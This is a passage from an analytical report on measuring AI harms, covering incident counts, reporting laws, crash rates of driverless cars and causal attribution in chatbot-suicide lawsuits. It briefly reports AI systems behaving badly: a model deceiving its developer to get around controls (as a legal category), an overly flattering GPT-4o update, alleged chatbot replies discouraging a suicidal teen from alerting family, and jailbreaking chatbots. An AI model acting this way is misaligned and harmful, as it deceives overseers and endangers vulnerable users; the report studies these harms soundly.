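These lists also include cases in which AI may have played no part. For *Death by AI*, Tuovinen searched three databases for deaths and near-deaths and found that robots were the largest category, with over 50 incidents. But many of those robots ran on ordinary programming or had a human operator. More than 30 of the incidents were fatal crashes of self-driving or partly self-driving cars, mostly Teslas, and it was often unclear whether Autopilot was on. Tuovinen adds that a popular make of car will have more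 crashes just because there are more cars of that make.

People can easily mistake a list of incident reports for a measurement. In 2026, the AI Incident Database published a blog post calling deepfake fraud "a default business model". Abraham and colleagues recount that four days later, the Guardian ran a story about deepfake fraud "on an industrial scale" and attributed the claim to a study.

### What the law makes companies report

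Mandatory reports don't depend on what journalists find interesting. Since 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report crashes of cars with more than the most basic automation. California has required crash reports from companies testing driverless cars since 2014. Both rules originally covered even trivial events. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, found a report about a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot.

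In June 2025, NHTSA raised its threshold for reporting crashes, bringing it closer to the usual one for calling the police. The number of reports should therefore fall even if the cars drive exactly as before. This is another false trend caused by a changing definition, but in the opposite direction.

Newer laws cover AI in general:

| Law | Who reports | What triggers a report | Position in October 2026 |
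|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of "high-risk" systems, such as hiring tools | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | Waiting for the high-risk rules |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations | A "critical safety incident" | In force since January 2026 |
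| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of similar models | Much the same as in California | Starts in January 2027 |

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident. One is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) counts if even one person is killed or injured as a result, and so does loss of control over a model. The fourth kind is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The 2026 agent breaches injured nobody, so they could probably qualify only as the fourth kind.

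Developers have 15 days to report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The public gets an anonymised summary once a year, starting in 2027. New York gives developers 72 hours to report. Its legislature first set the catastrophe threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, but later amendments brought the definitions close to California's. New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

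The EU's Omnibus, a package of amendments that entered into force in July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 73, the reporting duty that Santoro expected to start in August 2026, covers only high-risk systems, so in practice it has little to apply to before those dates. Under a separate duty, providers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office since August 2025.

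These laws would produce few reports about the six cases of harm discussed earlier. NHTSA would get a report of the driverless-car death, and California would get one about the bioweapon if it hurt more than 50 people. The AI Office might get one about the teenager's suicide if it happened in Europe and his chatbot ran on one of the largest models. Nobody would have to report the voice-clone scam or the lost job, and nobody would have to report the biased hiring screen before December 2027. None of the three AI laws makes companies report how often people used the system, so the reports alone can't produce a rate.

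### Three reasons for a count to rise

If every report describes a real harm and nobody reports the same one twice, the number of reports is the product of three quantities:

reports = exposure × harm per exposure × share reported

If people have 200 million conversations with a chatbot, one in a million ends in harm, and 5% of those harms get reported, there will be ten reports. The number of reports would also double if the number of conversations, the rate of harm or the share of harms reported doubled.

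The OECD monitor's average rose from 92 reported incidents a month in 2022 to 324 in 2025, a 3.5-fold increase. Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up* gives a similar figure for 2025, about 330 a month. The table shows what the increase would mean under different assumptions about growth in use and reporting. The growth figures in its first two columns are hypothetical.

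| Growth in use | Growth in the share reported | Harm per use | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 3.5 times as high | 3.5 times as high |
| 5 times | None | down 30% | 3.5 times as high |
| 5 times | 2 times | down 65% | 1.8 times as high |
| 2 times | 3.5 times | down 50% | unchanged |
| 5 times | Halved | up 41% | 7 times as high |

In the second row, each use of AI has become safer, but 3.5 times as many people get hurt. A company could truthfully report the first result and a hospital the second. A government could estimate how many people need help using only the number of reported incidents and the share of incidents that get reported. To find out whether the technology is getting safer, it would also need to know how much AI is used.

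Incidents have stayed a stable share of all the AI-related events that the OECD's system finds in the news, which is a hint about which row is closest. The count may be growing mainly because there is more news about AI. But a share of news events isn't a rate of harm per use, and journalists might write more about AI because it is hurting more people.

The share reported is the hardest to estimate because it requires knowing about cases that nobody reported. Epidemiologists sometimes estimate it by comparing two incomplete lists. If one list has 200 incidents, another has 150 and 30 appear on both, then the first list includes a fifth of the incidents on the second. If it also includes a fifth of all incidents, there were about 1,000. This works only if appearing on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to appear on the other. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor both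 rely on the news, so comparing them would miss many harms that were never in the news and overestimate the share reported. Comparing a news database with hospital records would be much better.

### What to divide by

Santoro calls the missing exposure figure "the denominator problem" and considers it the most important unsolved measurement problem in AI governance. In health care, part of the difficulty is having too many possible denominators. Santoro discusses three: model outputs, decisions in which a clinician responds to an AI recommendation, and patient encounters in which an AI system is running.

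The choice changes the rate a great deal. In this invented example, a hospital records 20 serious adverse events in a month among patients whose care involved AI:

| Denominator | Number in the month | Adverse events per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Model outputs | 1,000,000 | 0.2 |
| AI-assisted decisions | 40,000 | 5 |
| Patient encounters involving AI | 10,000 | 20 |

A single hospital stay can trigger hundreds of model outputs, most of which no clinician sees, and current records can't be used to link a particular output to what happened to the patient. Also, if the hospital's software starts updating each patient's risk score every hour instead of every four hours, the number of outputs could quadruple, and the first rate would fall to 0.05 even though no patient would be safer.

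The number of encounters is the easiest denominator to estimate from existing data, but counting encounters gives a visit in which AI tidied up the notes the same weight as one in which it suggested the diagnosis. Assisted decisions are the best denominator for judging the software, because each one is a point where it could have changed someone's care. Most electronic health records don't mark these decisions, though better logging could fix this. A patient may still care more about the rate per encounter, which is closer to the chance of something going wrong during a visit. None of these rates can show that AI caused the harm, because they would all include people who would have fallen ill anyway.

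### How small risks add up

A rate per use can look reassuringly small, but people use AI systems over and over. If each use carries the same chance of harm, p, and the uses are independent, the chance of at least one harm in n uses is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The part in brackets is the chance of getting through one use unharmed. Multiplying it by itself n times gives the chance of getting through them all. Take an AI-assisted medical decision with a 1 in 10,000 chance of seriously harming the patient:

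| Whose decisions | Number in a year | Chance of at least one serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| One patient | 30 | 0.3% |
| One doctor | 5,000 | 39% |
| One hospital | 100,000 | over 99.99% |

The hospital should expect about ten such harms a year, but a doctor has a 61% chance of not seeing any. A doctor who sees none might reasonably conclude from experience that the software is safe.

The formula can overstate how many people are harmed if the risk isn't spread evenly across users. For example, if a chatbot has an average risk of 1 in 100,000 per use and each user uses it ten times a day, the formula gives each user a 3.6% chance of harm in a year. But if all the risk falls on the most vulnerable 1% of users, their risk per use is 1 in 1,000. About 97% of them are harmed during the year, many more than once, but they make up just under 1% of all users.

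Shared software breaks the assumption that uses are independent. If 100 hospitals use separate systems, each with a 1% chance of a serious failure this year, there is a 63% chance that at least one fails. If they all depend on one supplier with the same 1% risk, the chance of any failure is 1%, but it would affect all 100 hospitals. The expected number of hospitals affected is one in both cases, but a health system would find it much harder to cope with 100 failures at once.

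In *From P(doom) to P(harm) in healthcare*, Loaiza-Bonilla and Thaker (2026) propose tracking this kind of accumulating risk with P(harm), the estimated probability that an encounter involving AI ends in an adverse outcome of at least a chosen severity within a chosen time. Independent reviewers check the encounters, and analysts adjust for how ill the patients were. Each estimate applies to one workflow and one model version.

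The proposal covers four local ways harm can occur: AI and clinicians disagree over complicated patients, clinicians trust the software too much, clinicians lose skills or never learn them, and consumer chatbots give bad advice about whether to seek care. It also covers a fifth, in less detail: failures that spread across hospitals with the same supplier. Loaiza-Bonilla and Thaker describe the evidence for all five as early and treat them as hypotheses to monitor. Both disclose industry ties, and Loaiza-Bonilla holds equity in two AI companies he co-founded.

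Estimating P(harm) separately for each model version is sensible, but it leaves few harms to count. If reviewers find six harms in 2,000 encounters, P(harm) is 0.3%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1% to 0.65%. If the next version causes twelve harms in another 2,000 encounters, the difference could easily be due to chance, and the supplier may replace that version before the hospital has enough cases to tell whether it is more harmful.

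### Borrowing from disease surveillance

During an epidemic, health officials also have to act on late and incomplete counts. In the early months of Covid-19, reported cases depended heavily on how many people could get a test. Governments therefore often worked with broad phases, such as acceleration or decline, and matched their measures to those. Abraham and colleagues, whose team includes the founder of the AI Incident Database, propose the same for AI incidents. They define six phases:

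- No evidenced occurrence: nobody has recorded an incident, which doesn't prove that none happened.
- Rare occurrence: incidents are sporadic, and the rate is very low.
- Rapid expansion and unmitigated: incidents grow faster than use, without effective controls.
- Endemic and unmitigated: the rate settles at a high level.
- Endemic and mitigated: incidents continue, but controls have made them less frequent and less severe.
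- Rare and mitigated: incidents are infrequent and mild, and the controls work.

The team corrects the raw count in three ways before assigning a phase. First, it adjusts for delays in recording incidents, which make counts for recent months too low. Driverless-car incidents, for example, took 170 days on average to be recorded. If half of all incidents normally reach the database within three months, six known cases from three months ago suggest a total of about twelve. Second, the team divides by a measure of exposure. Third, it uses Google searches to estimate how much of a rise comes from public attention. It then uses statistical programs to detect changes in the corrected series, and applies a set of rules to assign a phase based on the series' level and recent trend.

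Driverless cars are a rare case where the result can be checked, because companies testing them in California must report collisions within ten days and mileage every year. The researchers compared 75 incidents from the AI Incident Database, covered by 565 news reports between July 2014 and February 2025, with the state's records from 2019 onwards.

The database's monthly counts hardly matched the state's. The database had at most four incidents in a month, while the state had up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the monthly figures was 0.123, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Shifting one series by up to six months to allow for late news reports raised the correlation only to 0.199, which wasn't statistically significant. The two sources put a month in the same phase 15.3% of the time, against 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level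 agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.062. The news-based series had only two of the five turning points in the state's series.

Some of this mismatch may not come from journalists' choices about what to cover. There are so few incidents a month that chance would weaken the match even if the press covered a random sample of collisions. The database also includes incidents outside California and crashes of Teslas under human supervision. The exact percentages need checking too, because the paper gives the overlap as 85 months, although January 2019 to February 2025 is only 74. Even so, the news-based phases are not usable, because a regulator who relied on them would have been wrong most of the time.

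From December 2020 to November 2024, the number of incidents was flat, while incidents per million miles appeared to fall. Abraham and colleagues interpret this as growth in driving rather than in risk. They may be right, but the decline wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.274), so the data are also compatible with no change in the rate.

Nobody is required to report deepfake incidents, and deepfakes have no equivalent of miles driven to measure exposure. The team instead used stars on GitHub, a website where programmers share code and star projects to bookmark them. They added up the stars of eight popular deepfake tools, halving each star's weight every two years. They then used the stars and Google searches for "deepfake" to estimate how many incidents to expect each month, and examined the difference between the recorded and expected counts.

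Across 296 incidents from March 2017 to September 2025, the signal left after the corrections was low for 60 months, then jumped in March 2022 and stayed high for the remaining 43. The raw count didn't surge until 2023, so the corrections made the problem appear to start about a year earlier. The jump still appeared under different settings, including different rates at which stars lose their value. The paper links the jump to the release of two face-swapping tools, Roop and FaceFusion, but doesn't test that link.

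The bigger weakness is that stars don't reliably measure use. A scammer who uses a paid website never stars anything, and a programmer may star a tool out of curiosity and never run it. If deepfake use grew five times as fast as the number of stars, the harm per use could have fallen after March 2022. Changing how quickly a star loses its value can't reveal this error. Abraham and colleagues accept that their deepfake phases describe reporting relative to the available tools, not risk per use.

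The label also depends on judgement. The six-phase rules classify deepfakes since March 2022 as "endemic and mitigated", because the signal was moderately high but declining slightly. The researchers chose "unmitigated" instead, because nobody has shown that any measure reduced the risk at a structural level. They may well be right, but a government that relied only on the program's classification would have concluded that controls were working.

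The researchers therefore turn instead to panels of experts, who would combine the statistics with their knowledge of an industry. To show how this might work, they reexamined the driverless-car incidents without the state's records. They excluded Teslas and identified three turning points: Waymo's first incident in February 2016, the arrival of its rival Cruise in June 2022, and Cruise's exit after a robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in October 2023.

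This is a reasonable history of where driverless cars were on the road, but it shows little about how dangerous they were. The argument depends on the assumption that companies avoid making their cars more dangerous, so that risk depends on miles driven. Whether that is true is part of what a regulator would want to find out. Also, nobody convened a panel, and the researchers already knew what had happened. A better test would be to give several panels the news reports for a period they don't know well, ask each for a phase and a level of confidence, and compare their answers with the mandatory records.

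### Crash rates for driverless cars

Driverless cars have the best-measured incident rates of any AI system. People agree on what a crash is, miles are a natural denominator, and police records provide a baseline for human drivers. But no national rule makes companies report their mileage, so Santoro is too generous in saying that the denominator problem largely doesn't exist here. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, is the only major robotaxi operator that volunteers its driverless miles, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026).

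The newest figures come from Waymo itself and cover 271.3 million miles up to June 2026. The main outside check is a preprint by Teoh and colleagues for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers. It covers about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the study's overall rates.

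| Who calculated it | Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Waymo | Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Waymo | Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Teoh and colleagues | Serious enough to report to the police | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

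To get a comparable numerator, Teoh and colleagues started with 1,692 federal records. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents, and removing those that weren't crashes, weren't on public roads or happened under manual driving left 736 with a usable description. They read each description and judged that a reasonable person would have called the police in 22% of them. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than human drivers* reports that 64 of those were driverless Waymo crashes.

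Without that last filter, the result would have reversed. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) counts 455 driverless Waymo crashes in the federal files for the same years. Over 50 million miles, that is about 9.1 crashes per million miles, more than twice the human rate. This comparison would be badly unfair to Waymo, because human drivers rarely report a scratched bumper and a robotaxi company had to report one. Waymo estimates that 41% of its reported collisions changed a vehicle's speed by less than one mile per hour.

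Waymo deals with the reporting gap differently, by raising the human injury rate to include the 32% of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates never reach the police. If Waymo did this by dividing the police-reported rate by 0.68, the police-reported rate was about 2.56 per million miles, and without the correction Waymo's advantage over human drivers would shrink from 82% to 74%. The correction matters, but an error in it couldn't explain the whole advantage.

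The two studies disagree more about San Francisco. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there, while the IIHS study found 35% fewer crashes serious enough to involve the police. The studies counted different kinds of crashes over different years and used different human baselines. Waymo adjusts its baseline to match the parts of a city where its cars drive most, whereas the IIHS used the whole urban area. If Waymo's cars spent more time on the busiest streets, the IIHS baseline would understate how often human drivers crash on those streets. In Austin, the IIHS found Waymo's rate 4% higher than the human one, but warned that the sample was small.

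Some critics object to comparing Waymo with an average driver, who may be distracted or in an old car. They say the comparison mostly shows the value of automatic emergency braking, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). But in an insurance study covering 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). So newer equipment explains very little of the difference, though neither figure compares Waymo with only sober and attentive drivers.

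A better objection is that driverless cars often have nobody inside to hurt. Jang finds that 52% of driverless crashes in the federal data involved a car with no passenger. About 28% of the more serious driverless crashes injured someone, compared with 66% of similar human ones. When Jang left out the empty cars, the driverless figure rose to 44%, which removed about 42% of the gap. Waymo's injury rate per mile also counts miles driven without a passenger. If half of its miles were empty, the rate would be 1.34 per million miles with a passenger, about 64% below the human rate per vehicle mile.

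Jang also compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage data. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one car turns across another's path make up a smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers. This method can cover companies that keep their mileage secret, but it can't show who crashes less, because a fleet with twice as many crashes of every type would have the same mix.

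Waymo hasn't yet driven enough miles to analyze fatal crashes separately, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. American drivers have a little over one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so at that rate Waymo's 271 million miles would produce about three. A count of deaths can also include cases like one in the federal data from September 2025, when a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit him and drove off, according to Arizona Daily Star's *Data*. Waymo's rates count crashes regardless of fault, so nobody has to decide whether its software contributed.

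According to Infobae, the car-safety specialist Phil Koopman has a different objection, that totals like Waymo's can serve as publicity and play down traffic jams, minor incidents and unusual failures. A low injury rate is no evidence that a robotaxi won't block an ambulance, so blocked ambulances would need a separate count. But none of these objections comes close to reversing the main result, that Waymo's cars have injured people much less often per mile than human drivers on city streets in the places it serves.

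Outsiders can't extend that conclusion to the rest of the industry. The IIHS researchers found 50 crashes serious enough to report to the police involving Cruise's cars and 10 involving those of Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. Neither company provided the mileage needed to calculate a rate, so the counts don't show which was safer.

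## Judging whether an AI system caused a particular case

Counting the suicides that chatbots contribute to, unlike measuring a crash rate, requires attribution, which means judging whether AI caused an outcome. About 9 in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year, so among a billion users of a chatbot, roughly 90,000 would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone.

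Suppose a 34-year-old man dies by suicide after seven months of nightly conversations with a chatbot. He had been depressed at university, and he lost his job two months before he died. The transcript shows the chatbot agreeing with him that nothing would improve, but it doesn't show how the chatbot affected him, because he might have been just as hopeless without it.

Better evidence would connect a particular reply to something he did outside the chat. If he told the chatbot that he was going to confide in his brother, and cancelled the visit the morning after it advised him not to, the reply probably influenced him. A diary describing the same plan to die, written before he opened the account, would be evidence against such influence. Investigators would need to look for both kinds of evidence.

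### The but-for test

Courts usually start by asking whether the harm would have happened without ("but for") the defendant's conduct. This but-for test applies the counterfactual to one person.

Asking whether the harm would have happened without the AI system gives the wrong result when each of several causes was enough on its own. For example, a patient might ask two chatbots about a dose, get the same wrong answer from both, and end up in hospital after following it. If he would have trusted either chatbot alone, he would still have taken the dose without the other. By this test, neither chatbot caused the harm. Some legal theorists instead ask whether something was a necessary part of a set of conditions that was enough to cause the harm. The first chatbot's answer and the patient's trust in it were enough together, but his trust alone would not have been, so the answer counts as a cause.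 The second chatbot's answer counts as a cause for the same reason.

When several causes lead to a harm only in combination, the test has the opposite problem. If the 34-year-old died because of his depression, his job loss and the chatbot, and removing any one of them would have saved him, all three pass the test. A mental health charity, a trade union and an AI watchdog could each correctly count his death, but adding their totals together would count him three times. The test also gives no basis for saying that the chatbot was, for example, 20% responsible.

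Whether the chatbot caused the man's death also depends on what it is compared with. If he would have written the same thoughts in a notebook and died on the same day without a chatbot, then having one made no difference. But he might have lived if the chatbot had urged him to call his brother. Lawsuits over defective products often make this second kind of comparison, between the actual product and a safer design.

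### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI in October 2024, alleging that a chatbot had prompted her son, Sewell Setzer III, to kill himself, according to ABA Journal's *Google and chatbot maker settle lawsuit*. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) adds that he had been struggling with his mental health. A trial would therefore probably have had to consider how much the chatbot contributed to his death.

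The company's first defense, a January 2025 motion to dismiss, relied on the free speech protections of the First Amendment to the US Constitution, as George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) outlines. The judge let most of the case go ahead that May, but at that stage a court assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true without testing them.

The parties agreed to settle Garcia's case before a jury could test its claims. A court filing of January 7, 2026 showed that Garcia had reached an agreement with Character.AI, its two founders and Google, and the defendants also settled four other cases, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case.

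A settlement doesn't establish that an AI system caused the harm, because companies have reasons to settle even when they think they would win. Suppose a company sees a 10% chance of losing $100 million at trial and expects to spend $5 million on lawyers. Going to trial would cost it $15 million on average, so paying the family $12 million is cheaper even though the company expects to win. Families may also settle for reasons unrelated to the strength of their evidence, such as not wanting to hear a child's messages read out in court. The number of settled cases that a database records as "caused by AI" would therefore depend partly on how expensive trials are.

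A verdict is better evidence because a jury has heard both sides. In 2026, juries in Santa Fe and Los Angeles found that Meta's products were harmful to children, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Judge nixes Meta's attempts to quash star witness, key evidence* (2026). Meta is appealing both cases. Even a verdict that survives appeal is based only on the evidence one jury heard, and it can't show how many other children the products harmed.

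### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

The complaint alleges that ChatGPT gave him detailed information about suicide methods. According to Orlins in *Objection*, the complaint also alleges that he wanted to leave a sign in his room so that his family would find it and stop him, and that ChatGPT told him not to leave it. If the logs confirm this, it is the most important allegation for the but-for test, because it describes a specific moment when a different reply might have saved him.

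OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the teenager's death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI argues he had shown significant risk factors for several years before he used the chatbot, and that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* reports the company's claim that he told ChatGPT his suicidal thoughts had begun at 11, people he trusted had ignored his cries for help, and a higher dose of his medication had made him suicidal. OpenAI also blames his "misuse" of the product, because its terms prohibit asking for advice about suicide. The family's lawyer called this response "disturbing".

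Both sides take their evidence from the same chat logs. OpenAI (2025) says the complaint quotes selected passages that need more context, and it gave the court the transcripts under seal. In December 2025, OpenAI added that the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed.

The figures each side quotes don't settle whether ChatGPT was the cause. According to Orlins, the complaint says ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did, but some of those mentions could be in messages that urged him to get help. Nor do 100 referrals to a helpline cancel out one reply that discouraged him from letting his family know.

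The complaint also says that his use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to a few hundred in April, after OpenAI removed self-harm from a list of forbidden subjects. The increase fits the family's claim that the change drew him in, but he could also have been getting worse for other reasons and turned to the chatbot more often as a result.

In February 2026, a judge ordered that 12 lawsuits over ChatGPT, including Raine, be handled together, and paused them until a trial judge was assigned. Adam's father had opposed the move, according to San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). By August, the assigned judge had approved the plaintiffs' team of lead lawyers, as MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports. The families were still suing OpenAI on December 1, when KQED published *Families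 Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026), and there seems to have been no trial or ruling on causation in Raine.

Another suit in the same court involves fewer competing explanations. The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, say that he had no history of mental health problems and had used ChatGPT only occasionally for almost three years. They allege that in early 2026 it steered him from Stoic philosophy towards nihilism over three months, and that he died in April. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports the family's statement that police investigators named these conversations as a contributing factor. This is only the family's account. A person can also be suicidal without even their therapist knowing, as Sophie Rottenberg was, so the lack of recorded illness doesn't prove that Mathias was well.

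### Borrowing a scale from drug safety

Doctors who report a suspected drug reaction rarely have proof that the drug caused it. The World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden therefore provide the WHO-UMC scale, which has four main grades: certain, probable, possible and unlikely. Two other labels cover cases that need more information and cases that nobody can assess. Assessors consider whether the timing fits, whether something else could explain the reaction, whether it improved when the patient stopped taking the drug, and whether it came back when the patient took the drug again.

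A hypothetical 31-year-old woman starts talking to a chatbot in January about a dispute at work. By March she is chatting with it for four hours a night. In April she becomes convinced that colleagues are sending her coded messages, and the chatbot agrees. Her sister takes her phone away, and a doctor prescribes an antipsychotic the same day. In June she gets the phone back.

| Criterion | Evidence | Does it point to the chatbot? |
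|---|---|---|
| Timing | The delusion began after three months of growing use | Yes |
| Other explanations | She was sleeping four hours a night and was under stress at work | Unclear |
| Effect of stopping | The delusion faded within three weeks, but she was also taking medicine | Unclear |
| Effect of resuming | It returned within ten days of her resuming the chats, while she was still taking the medicine | Yes |

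"Possible" is a reasonable grade, though some assessors might choose "probable" because of the relapse. If she had recovered without medicine and had been sleeping normally before the delusion began, "probable" would be easier to defend. "Certain" also requires a specific, recognised reaction, and doctors don't yet recognise any disorder that only chatbots cause.

If the dispute made her sleep badly, her lost sleep is a rival explanation for the harm, but if the chatbot kept her awake, it may be how the chatbot harmed her. Data from a sleep tracker could show whether the lost sleep or the chatbot use came first.

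The scale works less well for chatbots than for drugs:

- A tablet contains the same chemical for every patient, while a chatbot writes something different each time. An update between April and June would mean that the woman had resumed with a different product.
- A patient usually takes a fixed dose, but chatbot users set their own, and people in distress may chat more because they are getting worse. Good timing is therefore weaker evidence.
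- Stopping seldom happens by itself. The woman also lost her late nights and gained her sister's attention.
- The scale asks what a drug did to a patient. It has no place for what a chatbot failed to do, such as directing a suicidal user to help.
- Death rules out any test of stopping or resuming.

Under a strict reading, the last problem leaves most suicides at "possible", however good the other evidence is. The Raine and Habib cases could then get the same grade, although OpenAI says Raine had been suicidal for years and Habib's family says he had been healthy. A scale for chatbot deaths would need other criteria, such as whether a reply changed what the person did next. Two assessors could grade each case separately to show how much the grade depends on the assessor.

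### The probability of causation

Statistics for a group can also give a rough probability for one person. If RR is the relative risk, meaning the rate of an outcome among exposed people divided by the rate among comparable unexposed people, then:

probability of causation = (RR − 1) / RR

Suppose 10 in every 100,000 non-users die by suicide in a year. With a relative risk (RR) of 1.5, there would be 15 deaths among 100,000 similar chatbot users. Five of the 15 are extra, so the probability that the chatbot caused any given one of the 15 deaths is 5/15, or 33%. With an RR of 3, there would be 30 deaths, 20 of them extra, and the probability would be 67%.

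The result is above 50% only if RR is above 2. Civil courts usually ask whether causation is more likely than not, and some American courts have used an RR of 2 as a threshold in cases about drugs and chemicals. If the true RR were 1.5 and 3,000 users died by suicide in a year, 1,000 of those deaths would be due to the chatbot, but no family could win in court on this number alone.

The formula relies on assumptions that often fail for an individual:

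- The RR has to reflect the chatbot's effect. If lonely people are both likelier to use it and likelier to die by suicide, RR could be 1.5 even if the chatbot is harmless. Estimating RR properly is a problem for population studies, and no reliable figure for chatbots and suicide seems to exist.
- The risk has to be similar for everyone. If the 10 expected deaths include one teenager and the 15 actual deaths include six, all five extra deaths are among teenagers. The probability is 5/6, or 83%, for a teenager and zero for an adult, although the average is still 33%.
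- The chatbot must not save anyone. If it prevents four of the 10 expected deaths and causes nine others, the total is again 15 and RR is again 1.5. But the chatbot caused nine of the 15 deaths, or 60%, and the formula still gives 33%.
- The chatbot must not merely bring deaths forward. If someone dies in March instead of November because of it, the annual total is the same, so the formula misses this harm.

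A court or case reviewer can start with the probability from the formula, but should be free to raise or lower it substantially based on the transcript of the specific case.

### How the harm came about

Even if AI clearly played a part in a harm, someone still has to find out which system was involved and how. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examines the "chain of harm", the events between the use of an AI system and the resulting injury or loss. CSET requires a direct link between the system's behaviour and the harm. Using cases from the AI Incident Database, Hoffmann identifies six mechanisms:

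| Mechanism | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | The developer builds a system to do harm | Apps that make fake nude images |
| Misuse | A user does harm with a system built for something else | Hateful messages in cloned celebrity voices |
| Attack | Someone interferes with the system or gets around its safeguards | Tricking a chatbot into explaining how to commit crimes |
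| AI failure | The system makes errors, breaks down or is biased | Software in Arkansas wrongly cuts disabled people's hours of care |
| Failure of human oversight | The people meant to catch errors don't | Staff confirm the results of faulty voice-matching software |
| Integration harm | The system works as intended but in an unsuitable setting | Scheduling software gives Starbucks staff unpredictable hours |

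AI failure was the most common mechanism in a random sample of 200 incidents. It was involved in 89 of them, though an incident can have several mechanisms. In 48 incidents (24%), Hoffmann had too little information about the system to tell harm by design from misuse, even though journalists had already investigated them.

Integration harm can be impossible to trace to one victim. After Chicago's police began using software that detects gunfire, its alerts sent officers out about 70 times a day, and police took longer to reach people who had called 911. A caller who was injured while waiting can't know whether an officer would have arrived in time without the software.

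### Which system, and which version

The victim of a voice-clone scam hears a familiar voice but never learns which model produced it. The scammer may have used a paid website or run a free model on his own computer, which leaves no company with a log. The case can still be counted in a total for AI fraud, but it can't be attributed to a particular developer.

Several companies may also share responsibility for one product. Hoffmann's example is an insurance company's customer service chatbot that runs on an OpenAI model. If it wrongly tells a customer that her policy covers a flood, the fault could lie with the model, the insurer's instructions to it or an out-of-date policy document. An engineer could look for the cause by repeating the question and changing one part at a time, but only if somebody had kept the original version of each part.

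Developers often update a model without changing its name. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it made the model too flattering. Someone who used GPT-4o throughout that month could have talked to the old version, the new one and then the old one again without being told. The lawyers who asked the San Francisco court to coordinate the ChatGPT cases argued that the cases involved the same product "and even version", but whether this is true depends on how finely "version" is defined.

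People often make decisions between the AI's output and the harm. In one of Hoffmann's cases, voice-recognition software flagged 97% of the recordings from an English test as suspicious. Two staff members had to agree before a result became invalid, and they invalidated more than half of the flagged tests. The British government then cancelled people's visas and began deportations. Without the software's flags, those people would probably have kept their visas, so the software passes the but-for test even though humans made every final decision.

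Sometimes a decision-maker reveals how much the software influenced a decision. An American judge admitted that a computer-generated risk score had led him towards a harsher sentence. More often, nobody knows how much influence it had, and the official record can be misleading. American investigators found many crashes in which a driver-assistance system had handed control to the driver less than a second before impact. If the record listed only who was in control at the moment of the crash, these crashes would be attributed to the drivers.

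Courts may treat a human decision as a reason not to hold a company liable. In lawsuits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that chatbots aren't liable for the criminal use of factual information (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). Even if OpenAI wins, the court may not have decided whether the shooting would have happened without ChatGPT. A harm count should therefore record causation separately from legal responsibility.

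### Records, and what they cost in privacy

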